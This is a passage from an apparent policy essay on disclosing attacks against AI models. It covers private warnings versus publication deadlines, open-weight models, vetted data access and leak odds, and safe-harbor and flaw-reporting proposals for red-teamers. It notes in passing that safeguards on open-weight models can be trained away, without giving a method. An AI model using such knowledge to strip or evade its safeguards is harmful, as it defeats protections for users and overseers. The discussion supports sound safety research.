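| Warn the developer and never publish, if it produces the fix | 50 |
| Warn the developer and never publish, if it does nothing | 80 |

A private warning works best if the developer acts on it, but the developer may not act without the prospect of publication. If it acts with probability q, never publishing leads to an average of 80 − 30q attacks, which is lower than 57.5 only if q is above 75%. Researchers who think the developer is less likely than that to act should set a date for publication, assuming that the date ensures a fix.

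The example assumes that one developer can solve the problem. If an attack works on several companies' models, researchers have to warn each company, and each may need a different amount of time to fix it. Some of these models may also have public weights. Their developers can release safer versions but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing an attack on such a model adds less danger, though, since someone with the weights can often train the safeguards away.

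Publishing the results while withholding the prompts or weights is often a sensible compromise. Kowal and colleagues did this with their method for removing safeguards, and AISI did it with most of its persuasion transcripts. Readers could still learn how well the models persuaded or complied. But outsiders can't fully check results without the underlying material, and a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct a method from its description.

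Vetted access lets other researchers check the work and build defences. OpenAI used it for GPT-2, and TRACE's restricted licence is a looser version. But files are easy to copy. If 50 groups receive a dataset and each has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Sharing with fewer groups would make a leak less likely, but would probably exclude the small groups that most need shared data. A developer that alone decides who qualifies could also turn away its critics.

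Outside testers need protection as well. A red-teamer who asks a chatbot for harmful content looks much like a malicious user, so the company may suspend their account or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to do either when people test in good faith.

In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect testers legally. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect, which would help with attacks that work on several models.

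Such a system would make it safer to report a flaw, but researchers would still have to decide how much to publish. The system also relies on someone being able to fix what the tester found. A tester who finds a method of manipulating people could inform the developers whose models carry it out, but a fraudster can use a model that no developer controls. The tester would then have to go to banks, messaging services and dating sites, which could limit the damage but not remove the weakness.
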